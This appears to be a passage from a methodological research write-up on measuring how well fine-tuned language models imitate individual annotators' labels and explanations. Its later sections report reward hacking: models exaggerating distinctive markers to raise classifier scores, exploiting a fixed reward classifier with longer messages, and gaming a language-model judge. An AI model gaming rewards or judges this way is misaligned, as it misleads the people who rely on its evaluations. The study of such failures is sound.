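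CAPO's lead over SFT on VariErr may be too small for this test. It is only about 0.02 in GC confidence, so a change could easily be noise. SFT's lead over prompting is a better target. It was about 0.35 for Qwen3-4B, and a researcher could measure fairly precisely how much of it remains without the markers.

Using two sets of markers is helpful because incomplete removal understates the markers' importance, while removing reasoning along with them overstates it. If a method's lead disappears after the mild removal, markers are the most likely explanation. If the lead survives the strict removal, and a nonlinear model can no longer predict the markers, these 20 features probably don't explain it, though vocabulary or label choice still might. If the lead survives the mild removal but not the strict one, the question remains open, because the strict set includes the words that annotators use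 to make their arguments.

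## Separating explanation style from label choice

Removing the surface markers does not change the labels, so a lead that remains could still come from answering "neutral" as often as the target annotator does.

### Two routes from the label to the score

Label choice can affect the classifier's score directly, because Chen and colleagues embed the label along with the explanation. Embedding the explanation alone would remove this direct effect, but label choice would still affect the wording, because people use different words to justify different labels. "Paraphrases" suggests entailment, and "no info about" suggests neutral. On R2, annotator 1's stock phrases "the same topic" and "different topics" make it nearly obvious whether the annotator gave a high or low score. A model that has learned to choose neutral often will also write "no info about" often, even if it has learned nothing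 else about the person.

Explanations can reveal the label almost completely. *e-SNLI* (2018), which added human explanations to the SNLI sentence pairs, trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimated about 97% for the same data with a different model, and about 85% for explanations of answers to commonsense questions. VariErr explanations may reveal less, since some are as cryptic as "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper."

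Generated explanations can leak the label more crudely. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) trained models on VariErr to predict each annotator's labels and write matching explanations. One generated explanation in the paper ends with "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)", which are the predicted probabilities of the three labels. A classifier could read the label from that sentence even if the explanation was poor.

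Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. A reason that gave no hint of what it supported would be a poor one. Leakage is a problem for the imitation score only because the score credits the label and the explanation together.

### How much the labels could explain

R2 shows how strong the effect could be. Annotator 2 gave high scores to 79.2% of the question pairs. Annotator 1 gave low scores to 59.2%, and so high scores to at most 40.8%. Someone who saw only one score, and guessed annotator 2 if it was high and annotator 1 otherwise, would be right about 69% of the time.

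With 20 scores, the guess becomes nearly certain. Suppose the rule is to choose annotator 2 if at least 13 of the 20 scores are high. If each score is an independent draw, the number of high scores follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X \ge 13) = \sum_{k=13}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

For annotator 2, with $p = 0.792$, this is 96.0%. For annotator 1, with $p = 0.408$, it is 2.5%, so the rule is right 97.5% of the time. On average, the rule identifies about 97% of the groups without using the explanations.

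Chen and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their score shares. It describes what a classifier could do if it read every score perfectly. A text embedding may represent the difference between 4 and −3 only weakly, and Chen and colleagues haven't tested how well $E_4$ preserves it. They could test this in minutes by fitting a regression that predicts the score from $E_4$.

Labels reveal much less about the annotator in VariErr. Annotators 2 and 3 differ most in how often they choose neutral, at 59% and 44%, but the best cutoff on the number of neutral labels in a group of 20 separates them only about 75% of the time. Counting entailments and contradictions as well would help somewhat, but other pairs of annotators are closer together. The classifier picks the right annotator out of four for at least 92% of human VariErr groups, so most of the information it uses there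 must come from the explanations.

One prompting result fits this difference between the datasets. Chen and colleagues also tested a prompt with a written profile of the annotator but no examples. With this prompt, Qwen3-4B gave the annotator's exact R2 score 27.8% of the time, slightly less often than with the base prompt, and its Feature KL was 2.740, compared with 0.130 after SFT. But its GC confidence was 0.649. On VariErr, GC confidence with the same kind of prompt was 0.234, about chance.

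The R2 profiles describe each annotator's scoring tendencies and list typical phrases, such as "the same topic and object". The model may therefore have become recognizable by leaning toward high or low scores, by repeating those phrases, or both. Telling these apart would require a classifier that sees only the scores.

### Comparing explanations within a label

The within-label comparison that Chen and colleagues propose is useful only if people's explanations still vary when the label is the same, and there is good evidence that they do. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators each judge the same hypotheses twice, first against a written premise and then against the photograph the premise described. The researchers examined 850 pairs of explanations, each pair by one annotator about one hypothesis.

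In 414 pairs, both the label and the reason changed. In 234, both stayed the same, and in 157 the person kept the label but gave a different reason. So among the clear cases where the label stayed the same, about 40% had a different reason. The rate would probably be lower in VariErr, because here the photograph supplied new evidence and the researchers had selected hypotheses on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Still, someone's label clearly doesn't determine their reason.

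The chain rule for KL divergence shows what the proposed comparison removes. Write $p$ for the person's distribution and $q$ for the model's, $y$ for the label, and $f$ for a feature of the explanation, such as whether it contains a modal word. Then

$$D\big(p(y,f)\,\|\,q(y,f)\big) = D\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big) + \sum_y p(y)\, D\big(p(f \mid y)\,\|\,q(f \mid y)\big)$$

The left side measures how far the model is from the person in label and feature together. The first term on the right is the mismatch in label priors. The second, label-conditioned Feature KL, is the average mismatch in explanations within each label, weighted by how often the person uses that label. Ordinary Feature KL, $D(p(f)\,\|\,q(f))$, ignores the labels, so a difference in label priors can raise it and opposite errors within two labels can cancel out.

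Suppose a person labels 70% of items neutral and 30% entailment, and uses modal words in 60% of neutral explanations and 10% of entailment ones. Overall, 45% of the person's explanations contain a modal word. Model A chooses neutral 40% of the time but uses modal words at the person's rate within each label. Model B matches the person's label shares but uses modal words in 45% of its explanations for each label.

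| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral and entailment shares | 40% and 60% | 70% and 30% |
| Modal words in neutral and entailment explanations | 60% and 10% | 45% and 45% |
| Modal words overall | 30% | 45% |
| Ordinary modal KL | 0.050 | 0 |
| Label KL | 0.184 | 0 |
| Within-label modal KL | 0 | 0.120 |

Model A explains each label as the person does, and its only fault is choosing the labels in different proportions. Model B matches how often the person writes "could" but not when they write it. Ordinary Feature KL still makes model B look perfect and model A look flawed. This matters for someone like VariErr's annotator 2, who uses "could" to leave a question open, because model B would copy the word without copying that use.

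### Whose label to condition on

A model often chooses a different label from the annotator, so the researcher has to decide whose label defines the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping by the gold label, the one the target annotator gave. Human and generated explanations in each group then concern the same items, but many of the generated ones defend a different label. After SFT, Llama-3.2-3B matches the annotator's VariErr label only 51% of the time, so nearly half of its explanations would be in the wrong group.

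This would make model A look worse than it is. Suppose model A labels 40 of 100 items neutral, and all 40 are among the 70 that the person labeled neutral. It labels the other 30 entailment, and its explanations for them seldom use a modal word. Its modal rate across the 70 items is then 39% instead of 60%, and the within-label divergence rises from 0 to 0.065, although its style within each label hasn't changed.

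Grouping the model's explanations by the label it generated avoids this problem. It shows how the model writes once it has chosen neutral. However, the person's neutral explanations and the model's may then concern different items, which makes features that depend on the item, such as overlap with the premise, harder to interpret.

Another option is to keep only the items on which the person and the model chose the same label, so that the explanations being compared share both an item and a label. For Llama-3.2-3B this leaves about 51 of each annotator's 100 VariErr test items, probably the easier ones. To compare SFT with CAPO, a researcher would have to keep only the items on which both versions matched the person's label, because otherwise the two would be scored on different items.

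Because the models write the label before the explanation, a neater solution is to fill in the person's label and have the model write only the explanation. This keeps every item in the comparison and ensures that the labels match. The model will sometimes have to explain a label it wouldn't have chosen, and those explanations may be unusual, so it would make sense to report them separately.

Small samples are a problem for all these versions. Splitting the explanations by label increases the divergence due to chance, which was about 0.04 for a feature with five bins. A rare label has fewer explanations, so chance adds more to its divergence, but that divergence also gets less weight in the average, and the two effects cancel. Each label therefore adds about 0.04 however common it is, and three labels bring the total to 0.12, as much as model B's whole error.

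R2 has 11 possible scores, so a researcher would have to merge them into perhaps three ranges. To estimate the chance level, the researcher can split one person's explanations into random halves, calculate the same measure between the halves, and adjust for their smaller size. Only a divergence clearly above that level is evidence about the model.

### Taking the labels out of the classifier

Label-conditioned Feature KL covers only countable features. To measure how much the imitation score itself depends on labels, a researcher has to change the classifier's input.

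The simplest test uses two more classifiers, one that sees only the labels in each batch and one that sees only the explanations. Chen and colleagues report neither. The label-only classifier needs only a count of each label among the 20 responses, with no embedding. If it were as confident about the R2 outputs as the full classifier, label priors alone could account for the score. The explanation-only classifier would show how recognizable the outputs are without the stated label, though words like "paraphrases" would still help it classify them.

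Balancing the groups removes both ways the classifier could pick up label priors. Every batch, whoever wrote it, would contain the same mix of labels, such as ten neutral, six entailment and four contradiction responses on VariErr. Everyone's batches would then have the same number of neutral labels and the same amount of wording that comes with neutral. The training batches need the same balance as the test batches, since otherwise the classifier would still learn to associate neutral with annotator 2.

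Balancing batches on R2 would mean reusing a few items heavily. Annotator 2 gave lower scores to only about 21 of the 100 test items, and a batch with ten high scores and ten others would need ten of those items. Each of them would appear in nearly half of that annotator's batches.

Reweighting keeps all the texts and gives the rarer ones more influence on the average. If the common target is share $s(y)$ for each label and annotator $a$ uses it with share $p_a(y)$, each text gets the weight

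$$w = \frac{s(y)}{p_a(y)}$$

To bring R2's annotator 2 down to 50% high scores, each high-scoring response would count 0.63 times and every other response 2.4 times. An estimate from 100 responses weighted this way would be only about as precise as one from 66 equally weighted responses.

The label shares also need to come from the same items for everyone. In the version of VariErr that Sarumi and colleagues used, the same four annotators labeled the training and development sets, but contradiction made up 19.4% of the training labels and 30.5% of the development labels. A change in label shares between two sets of items may therefore reflect the items more than the people.

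Equalizing label shares across annotators doesn't make their decisions comparable. An annotator who gives high scores freely will give them to some question pairs that a stricter annotator would score low, so the two annotators' explanations for high scores cover different material. Comparing only responses with the same label on the same item would avoid this. In the VariErr training data, 1,736 of the 2,816 possible pairs of responses to the same item have the same label. On R2, only 992 of 3,600 pairs have exactly the same score, though 1,874 are within one point.

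### What the explanation adds to the label

Subtracting the label-only classifier's accuracy from the explanation-only classifier's can understate what the explanations contribute. Suppose there are two annotators, and the label shows who wrote half of the responses but gives no clue about the rest, while the explanation shows who wrote only the other half. Each classifier identifies the annotator in its half and guesses on the rest, so each is right 75% of the time and the difference is zero. Yet adding the explanations to the labels would raise accuracy from 75% to 100%.

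*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a better comparison for a similar problem: measuring what a language model's internal layers reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. They trained one classifier on the word alone and another on the word and the layer together, then subtracted the first result from the second. By this measure, the language model RoBERTa kept part-of-speech information into much deeper layers than had appeared when the word-only result was subtracted from the result for the layer alone.

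For annotators, the label would be the baseline. Write $H(a \mid y)$ for the average uncertainty about the annotator that remains when a classifier sees the label, and $H(a \mid y, e)$ for what remains when it also sees the explanation:

$$\text{information added by the explanation} = H(a \mid y) - H(a \mid y, e)$$

In practice, each term is the classifier's average negative log-probability for the correct annotator on held-out texts. The same pair of classifiers can score generated batches by how much the explanations raise the log-probability of the intended annotator compared with the labels alone.

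For batches of 20, a single average embedding would lose the link between each label and its explanation, so a habit such as using negation only with contradiction would disappear. Keeping a separate average for each label solves this, and the classifier can still be a logistic regression. However, what is "added by the explanation" includes surface markers, so this test must be used alongside marker removal.

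### Adjusting for explanations that leak

Hase and colleagues faced the leakage problem when evaluating how models explain their own answers. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, asks how much an explanation $e$ helps an observer predict a model's output $\hat{y}$ from the input $x$. The observer is itself a language model. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. The measure calculates the benefit separately for non-leaking and leaking explanations and gives the two groups equal weight:

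$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the observer is right and 0 otherwise. If the measure were adapted to annotator imitation, the observer would predict the annotator instead of the output, first from the label alone and then from the label and explanation. The two groups would again separate explanations that reveal the label from those that don't.

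Weighting the two groups equally stops the larger one from dominating, but it can make the result depend on very few texts. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that frequent leakage may overwhelm the averaging. If 97 of 100 explanations leak, the other three determine half the score. If one of those three changed from wrong to right, the score would rise by about 17 percentage points. Reporting the two groups separately, with their sizes, is safer than averaging them.

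Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that automated observers may make little use of explanations. They had language models predict a classifier's outputs on test cases chosen so that the classifier was right on half of them. An observer that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. With only the task description and the class names, observers matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

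Poché and colleagues then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the observer would need the explanations. A trivial baseline that gave the class name and nothing else about the classifier now beat every real explanation method. The researchers recommend including such a baseline whenever the labels are hidden.

Researchers could build a similar baseline for annotator imitation from human texts by keeping annotator 2's labels but replacing the explanations with ones that other annotators wrote for the same labels, on the same items where possible. If the group classifier still assigned these batches to annotator 2, it would be responding mainly to label choice. Stock sentences such as "The answer is neutral" would be easier to produce, but they differ so much from the training texts that the classifier's response would be hard to interpret.

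A leak can inflate label accuracy as well. Sarumi and colleagues report that one of their two methods for modeling explanations raised macro-F1 for the annotators' labels from 70.5 to 92.3. In that method, a separate model writes the explanation after the classifier makes its prediction, so it is unclear how the explanation could improve the labels so much. They say the explainer's training prompts contained the annotator's true labels and that they inserted the classifier's predicted probabilities at test time. If the true labels also remained in the test prompts, that would explain the increase.

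### When preference pairs have different labels

CAPO's same-label rule for VariErr is itself a control for label choice. Because the label comes first, the probability of a whole response is the probability of its label times the probability of the explanation given that label. On a log scale, the quantity that CAPO tries to increase therefore splits in two:

$$r(z^+) - r(z^-) = \big[r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big] + \big[r(e^+ \mid y^+) - r(e^- \mid y^-)\big]$$

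The first bracket is zero when the target and the other person have the same label. When their labels differ, the model can also lower the loss by making the target's label more probable and the other person's less probable.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens without the rule. For R2, where exact matches are scarce, the main version of CAPO allows scores to differ by one point, and the loosest version allows any difference. The score error in the table is the average distance from the annotator's score.

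| Model and dataset | Allowed pairs | Training pairs | Accuracy | Score error | GC confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | Same label | 1,700 | 0.627 | | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | Any label | 2,740 | 0.575 | | 0.918 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | Same label | 1,700 | 0.512 | | 0.924 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | Any label | 2,740 | 0.517 | | 0.959 |
| Qwen3-4B, R2 | Within one point | 1,476 | 0.455 | 1.49 | 0.964 |
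| Qwen3-4B, R2 | Any score | 3,600 | 0.448 | 1.53 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, R2 | Within one point | 1,476 | 0.460 | 1.47 | 0.985 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, R2 | Any score | 3,600 | 0.415 | 1.79 | 0.996 |

In all four cases the outputs became easier to recognize, but in three of them the model became worse at predicting the annotator's decisions. The clearest example is Llama-3.2-3B on R2. Its GC confidence is almost perfect, but its scores are further from the annotator's than before. One likely reason is that the model exaggerates the annotator's general tendency to score high or low.

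The ablation can't confirm this, because the looser rules also provide more training pairs, and some of the increase in confidence may come from more training. Llama-3.2-3B on VariErr also gained confidence without losing accuracy. A run with only 1,700 unrestricted pairs would separate the two explanations, and so would a table of how often each model gave each label.

The conservative rules make it less likely that CAPO's own gains come from label choice, but they constrain only training, so label choice can still affect the classifier score. SFT trains the model on the target's labels before CAPO begins, and every response the group classifier scores still includes a label. On R2, the one-point tolerance also allows some scoring differences in the training pairs.

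### One adapter for everyone

The best evidence that the score measures more than label accuracy comes from the shared version of SFT. For this version, Chen and colleagues trained a single adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged model) on all four annotators, whereas the main version uses a separate adapter for each annotator.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, shared | Accuracy, separate | GC confidence, shared | GC confidence, separate |
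|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.312 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | 0.575 | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-4B, R2 | 0.443 | 0.450 | 0.800 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, R2 | 0.385 | 0.450 | 0.305 | 0.963 |

On VariErr, the shared adapter is as accurate as the separate ones for Qwen3-4B and more accurate for Llama-3.2-3B, but its GC confidence is close to chance with both models.

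Two models can be equally accurate at predicting a person's labels but differ in how closely they match the person's label prior, because accuracy counts matches on individual items and the prior is the overall share of each label. Suppose a person labels 59 of 100 items neutral, and two models each match the person on 63 items. The first model labels 18 of the neutral items something else and 19 other items neutral, so it uses neutral 60 times, close to the person's 59. The second model's 37 errors are all neutral items that it labeled something else, so it uses neutral only 22 times.

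The shared adapter could likewise be giving all four annotators the same average mix of labels, while the separate adapters reproduce each person's own mix. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared adapter may have learned an average way of annotating and made little use of the annotator's number. If so, some of the gap in GC confidence could still come from label priors.

Label choice probably explains little of the gap between 0.312 and 0.845 on VariErr. The human annotators' use of neutral is too similar to produce a gap that large, unless the separate adapters greatly exaggerate the differences. The explanations must account for most of it. This doesn't show that the explanations differ in reasoning, because the shared adapter also matched the surface markers less well. Its Feature KL for Qwen3-4B on VariErr was 0.280, compared with 0.084 for the separate adapters.

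R2 is harder to interpret. Even with a shared adapter, Qwen3-4B reached 0.800, while Llama-3.2-3B reached only 0.305. Qwen3-4B may have scored high because strong scoring tendencies and stock phrases are easy to learn from an annotator's number.

### Varying the label and the writer independently

All these comparisons would be easier to interpret if the labels and explanations came from different sources. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this kind of design to separate the effect of the reasoning text from the effect of the model reading it. They took seven models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering and gave each one the chains written by the others. The items came from ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each item and is also the source of VariErr's sentence pairs.

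For every combination of text and reader, they measured accuracy and how closely the model's probabilities for the three labels matched the crowd's. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation the text and the reader each accounted for. On the items from MNLI, the collection that VariErr uses, the text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. But the reader accounted for 83.3% of the variation in how well the whole distribution matched, and the text for only 8.7%. For the ranking of the labels, the reader accounted for 71.1% and the text for 13.1%.

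The reasoning text determined which label got the highest probability, while the spread of the remaining probability depended largely on the model's existing preferences. A model's preferences among labels can persist whatever reasoning it is given, which is a good reason to measure label choice and explanations separately.

The text's influence on the top label may be partly leakage. Chen, Hull and colleagues cut each chain into ten pieces and repeated the analysis after each piece. The text accounted for 4.3% of the variation in accuracy after five pieces, 65.2% after nine, and 99.5% after all ten. They suggest this is because the chains usually end by stating the answer, but they didn't test chains with the conclusion removed.

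The same design would work for annotator imitation because the models write the label before the explanation. For every test item, a researcher would give each of the four adapters each of the four annotators' labels in turn and have it write an explanation for each one. This would produce 16 combinations of label source and adapter, with 100 explanations in each. The group classifier would then score batches in which, for example, annotator 2's adapter explains annotator 3's labels.

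If the classifier assigned those batches to annotator 3, the score would depend mainly on label choice. If it assigned them to annotator 2, the score would depend mainly on the explanations, through either their wording or their reasoning. The swap would change nothing on items where the two annotators had chosen the same label, so only the items where they disagreed are informative. On those items, the adapter has to explain a label that its annotator didn't choose, so a researcher would need to read some of the explanations to check that they still support the label.

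## When a model is trained or selected to satisfy the classifier

So far, the classifier has only measured finished models. If researchers also use its score to train a model or to choose between versions, they favor whatever raises the score, and the easiest way to raise it is often to exaggerate an annotator's most distinctive markers. The classifier learned only to tell four people apart, so it does not penalize exaggeration. If modal words point to annotator 2, adding more of them keeps raising annotator 2's score, even when the text has more than anything annotator 2 ever wrote.

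### How exaggeration beats accuracy

Suppose one person uses a modal word in 40% of explanations and another in 20%. An ideal classifier counts how many of 20 explanations contain one and calculates the probability that the first person wrote them all. The table shows the average result for models that imitate the first person but use modal words at different rates. The ImiScores are calculated as if outputs aimed at the second person matched that person's 20% rate.

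| Model's modal rate | Confidence | ImiScore | KL divergence from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.38 |

The model with a rate of 80% gets the best score, although at least 40 of every 100 of its explanations contain a modal word where the first person used none. Measured by divergence, it matches the first person much worse than a model that writes "could" as often as the second person does. The extra modal words may affect more than style, since a "could" can leave open a question that the first person would have settled.

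### Scores above 1

An ImiScore above 1 means a model's batches are easier to recognize than the person's own. Llama-3.2-3B reached 1.008 on VariErr and 1.006 on R2 when CAPO could pair responses with any labels or scores, and Qwen3-4B reached 1.002 on R2. Chen and colleagues warn that such scores do not indicate more authentic behavior and that preference training may amplify artifacts.

These excesses are small enough to be noise. For the main version of Llama-3.2-3B on VariErr, the 95% interval from resampling the test items ran from 0.910 to 1.028. But the ImiScore also can't go far above 1, because the annotators' own texts already score 0.951 on VariErr and 0.991 on R2. If the classifier gave every batch a confidence of 1, the ImiScore would be about 1.05 (1/0.951) on VariErr and 1.009 (1/0.991) on R2. A perfect imitation and a gross caricature would therefore differ by less than 0.01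 on R2.

Whether a score exceeds 1 also depends on the classifier's training texts. When the classifier is trained only on the training split, the main CAPO version of Llama-3.2-3B has a confidence of 0.885 on VariErr, almost the same as the annotators' 0.889, so its ImiScore would be about 0.995 instead of 0.964. With this classifier, the versions without pair restrictions would probably score further above 1 than reported.

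### A training objective with no stopping point

Chen and colleagues didn't train their models on the classifier's score, but CAPO's objective can also favor exaggeration. SFT doesn't favor it, because its loss is lowest when the model uses modal words exactly as often as the person does.

Take the two people from the example, and suppose that SFT has already brought the model to the correct 40%. If the two people's wording is independent, 32% of CAPO's pairs have a modal word only in the target's response (0.4 × 0.8), and 12% have one only in the other person's (0.6 × 0.2). The remaining pairs don't affect this marker. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the model's log-odds of using a modal word. The relevant part of the loss is

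$$-0.32\,\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.12\,\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

It is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ equals 0.32/0.44, which makes $\beta\Delta$ about 0.98. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so $\Delta$ is 9.8, and the modal rate at the minimum is 99.99%.

Real training stops far short of this. Chen and colleagues made a single pass through the pairs with a low learning rate, and real responses differ in many ways at once. Still, the calculation shows that the objective pushes a model past the person's own rate, so the length of CAPO training matters.

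### Choosing a checkpoint

Chen and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, every 10 steps. For each checkpoint, they generated responses to the development items and grouped them by target annotator. They kept the checkpoint whose responses received the highest confidence from a group classifier trained on the human training texts. The classifier that produced the reported scores has the same design and was trained on a larger set that includes the same texts.

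A model could therefore score well because the selection favored quirks that raise both classifiers' scores. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared the checkpoint they selected with the one that had the lowest development loss and with the last one. Judge accuracy in the table is the share of single outputs that a separate language model matched to the intended annotator.

| Model and dataset | Checkpoint chosen by | GC confidence | Judge accuracy | Feature KL |
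|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | Classifier | 0.924 | 0.297 | 0.121 |
| | Development loss | 0.944 | 0.273 | 0.098 |
| | Last checkpoint | 0.942 | 0.292 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | Classifier | 0.867 | 0.328 | 0.081 |
| | Development loss | 0.877 | 0.312 | 0.066 |
| | Last checkpoint | 0.867 | 0.320 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, R2 | Classifier | 0.985 | 0.530 | 0.187 |
| | Development loss | 0.981 | 0.520 | 0.149 |
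| | Last checkpoint | 0.985 | 0.527 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3-4B, R2 | Classifier | 0.964 | 0.560 | 0.112 |
| | Development loss | 0.967 | 0.520 | 0.134 |
| | Last checkpoint | 0.964 | 0.530 | 0.112 |

Selecting checkpoints by classifier doesn't explain CAPO's lead over SFT. The selected checkpoint never had the highest GC confidence outright, and every checkpoint in the table beat the corresponding SFT model on that measure.

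Small differences in judge accuracy are weak evidence. In three of the four cases, the checkpoint the classifier chose and the last checkpoint match to three decimals on every other measure, so they are almost certainly the same checkpoint, yet their judge accuracies differ by up to 0.03. The gap between 0.297 and 0.273 for Llama-3.2-3B on VariErr, about 10 of 400 outputs, could easily come from the same inconsistency.

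The comparison also can't rule out exaggeration during training. All the checkpoints come from CAPO, and the development loss is CAPO's loss on other items, so it also rewards contrast between annotators.

Llama-3.2-3B on R2 gives some reason for concern, because it became easier to recognize after CAPO even though its markers matched less well. Its checkpoint with the lowest development loss falls between SFT and the last checkpoint on both GC confidence and Feature KL, as we would expect if exaggeration grew during training. The other three cases show no such steady pattern.

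### Target confidence and leakage

Chen and colleagues compared SFT and CAPO by splitting the score into target confidence and leakage. Leakage is the average probability that the classifier assigns to an annotator for outputs aimed at the other three annotators. They concluded that CAPO generally improves both measures.

But these two quantities aren't independent, because the classifier's four probabilities add up to 1. If there are equally many batches for each target, the average confidence $C$ and the average leakage $L$ must satisfy

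$$C + 3L = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{1 - C}{3}$$

The reported figures don't.

| Model and dataset | Method | GC confidence in main results | Confidence in the split | Reported leakage | Leakage implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, R2 | SFT | 0.963 | 0.873 | 0.091 | 0.042 |
| | CAPO | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B, R2 | SFT | 0.929 | 0.840 | 0.091 | 0.053 |
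| | CAPO | 0.964 | 0.882 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | SFT | 0.909 | 0.699 | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| | CAPO | 0.924 | 0.697 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | SFT | 0.845 | 0.703 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| | CAPO | 0.867 | 0.729 | 0.130 | 0.090 |

With the reported leakage, the probabilities would add up to between 1.11 and 1.15. Chen and colleagues don't explain this or the lower confidence values, and they don't specify the group size or classifier used for the split. Smaller groups could explain the lower confidence. Unequal numbers of batches, or a classifier whose probabilities don't add up to 1, could explain the leakage.

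Until the setup is known, the split shouldn't count as separate evidence that CAPO improves the imitation in two ways. If the formula holds, any rise in average confidence must lower average leakage. Exaggeration would also lower leakage, because it moves each annotator's outputs away from the others'. A four-by-four table of the average probability for each pair of target and annotator would be more useful, because it would show which annotators the classifier confuses.

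### Caricature in simulated people

Exaggeration also occurs without training on a classifier. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned respondents' answers to a US election survey into written personas and had language models answer questions as those people. If a respondent had rated a group at 90 or above out of 100, the persona included a line such as "You love Democrats". For ratings of 10 or below, the line used "hate" instead.

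An imitation can match people on one measure and still caricature them on another. The simulated people preferred their own party to the other by about 15 points more than the real respondents did. Removing the love and hate lines brought this preference down to the survey's level but barely changed how they judged each other's character. With the full personas, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean. That changed only after the researchers also removed the line stating each person's party.

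Written profiles may have a similar effect on annotator imitation. With a profile but no examples, Qwen3-4B's Feature KL on VariErr was 4.391, compared with 2.394 for the base prompt. Adding 50 examples to the profile reduced it to 0.476. A profile that lists typical phrases may lead the model to use them everywhere, whereas examples show how often the person uses them. On R2, however, the profile brought the markers closer, so the effect isn't general.

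CoMPosT, an earlier framework, measures exaggeration separately from distinguishability. According to *Shachi* (2025), one score tests whether a simulated person is distinguishable from a default one, and another measures how far the simulation amplifies features that link the person to the topic. GC confidence resembles the distinguishability score, but Chen and colleagues' evaluation has no equivalent of the exaggeration score.

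### What happens when a style score becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates texts and learns to produce more of the kind that earns a high reward. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task better. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), its most common form is exploiting writing style, especially length.

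In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write like people who use AI assistants. Its reward came from a classifier that distinguished real users' messages from simulated ones. With a fixed classifier, the model reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. They then retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the model's latest outputs so that it could learn to detect each new exploit.

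Training on a reward can also make imitations seem more human than real people's responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a language model compare each imitation with the real person's response on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the imitation was much more likely to be the real one. They capped the reward at a score of 5 because a model that looks much more human than the person is probably exploiting the judge, which they had seen happen in early experiments.

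Even with that cap, people who compared chat messages picked the imitation over the real user's message 57% of the time (95% interval 52% to 62%). On Reddit comments, the figure was 50%. The chat result resembles an ImiScore above 1, and the judges were people who had seen the user's earlier messages.

Other measures can't register overshoot. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained models to write like four novelists, using a neural measure of authorial similarity both as the main reward and to report the results. The measure gives a score of 1 to any similarity at or above the 75th percentile for texts by the same author. The Jane Austen model averaged 0.984. A story that was more typical of Austen than her own writing would have scored the same as a faithful one. The researchers acknowledge that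 their small set of 50 plots could encourage repeated patterns that earn high rewards, such as similar openings.

Rewarding the content of an explanation instead of its style doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for covering the points in human critiques and learned to write far too many critiques. When the measure also penalized irrelevant points, the model repeated identical critiques after longer training.

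Selecting outputs can have similar effects without any training. Pagan and colleagues generated 20 candidate replies to each social media message. The candidate closest in meaning to the user's real reply was also the one their feature-based classifier scored as most human-looking only 5% to 10% of the time, when chance would give 5%. Choosing replies for their human-like surface was therefore almost no help in finding the one that best matched what the person had said.

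### Safeguards

The easiest change is to select the checkpoint whose confidence is closest to what the same classifier gives the annotator's own development texts, rather than the checkpoint with the highest confidence. This applies Wang and colleagues' cap to selection, which no longer rewards checkpoints for exceeding the human level.

The classifier used to report results should also differ in design from the one used to select the model. *PersonalBench* (2026), for example, scores imitations of 50 authors with three independent measures. Changing only the embedding may not be enough, because two embeddings can respond to the same markers. Training the two classifiers on separate halves of the human texts would help keep them from learning the same accidental patterns.

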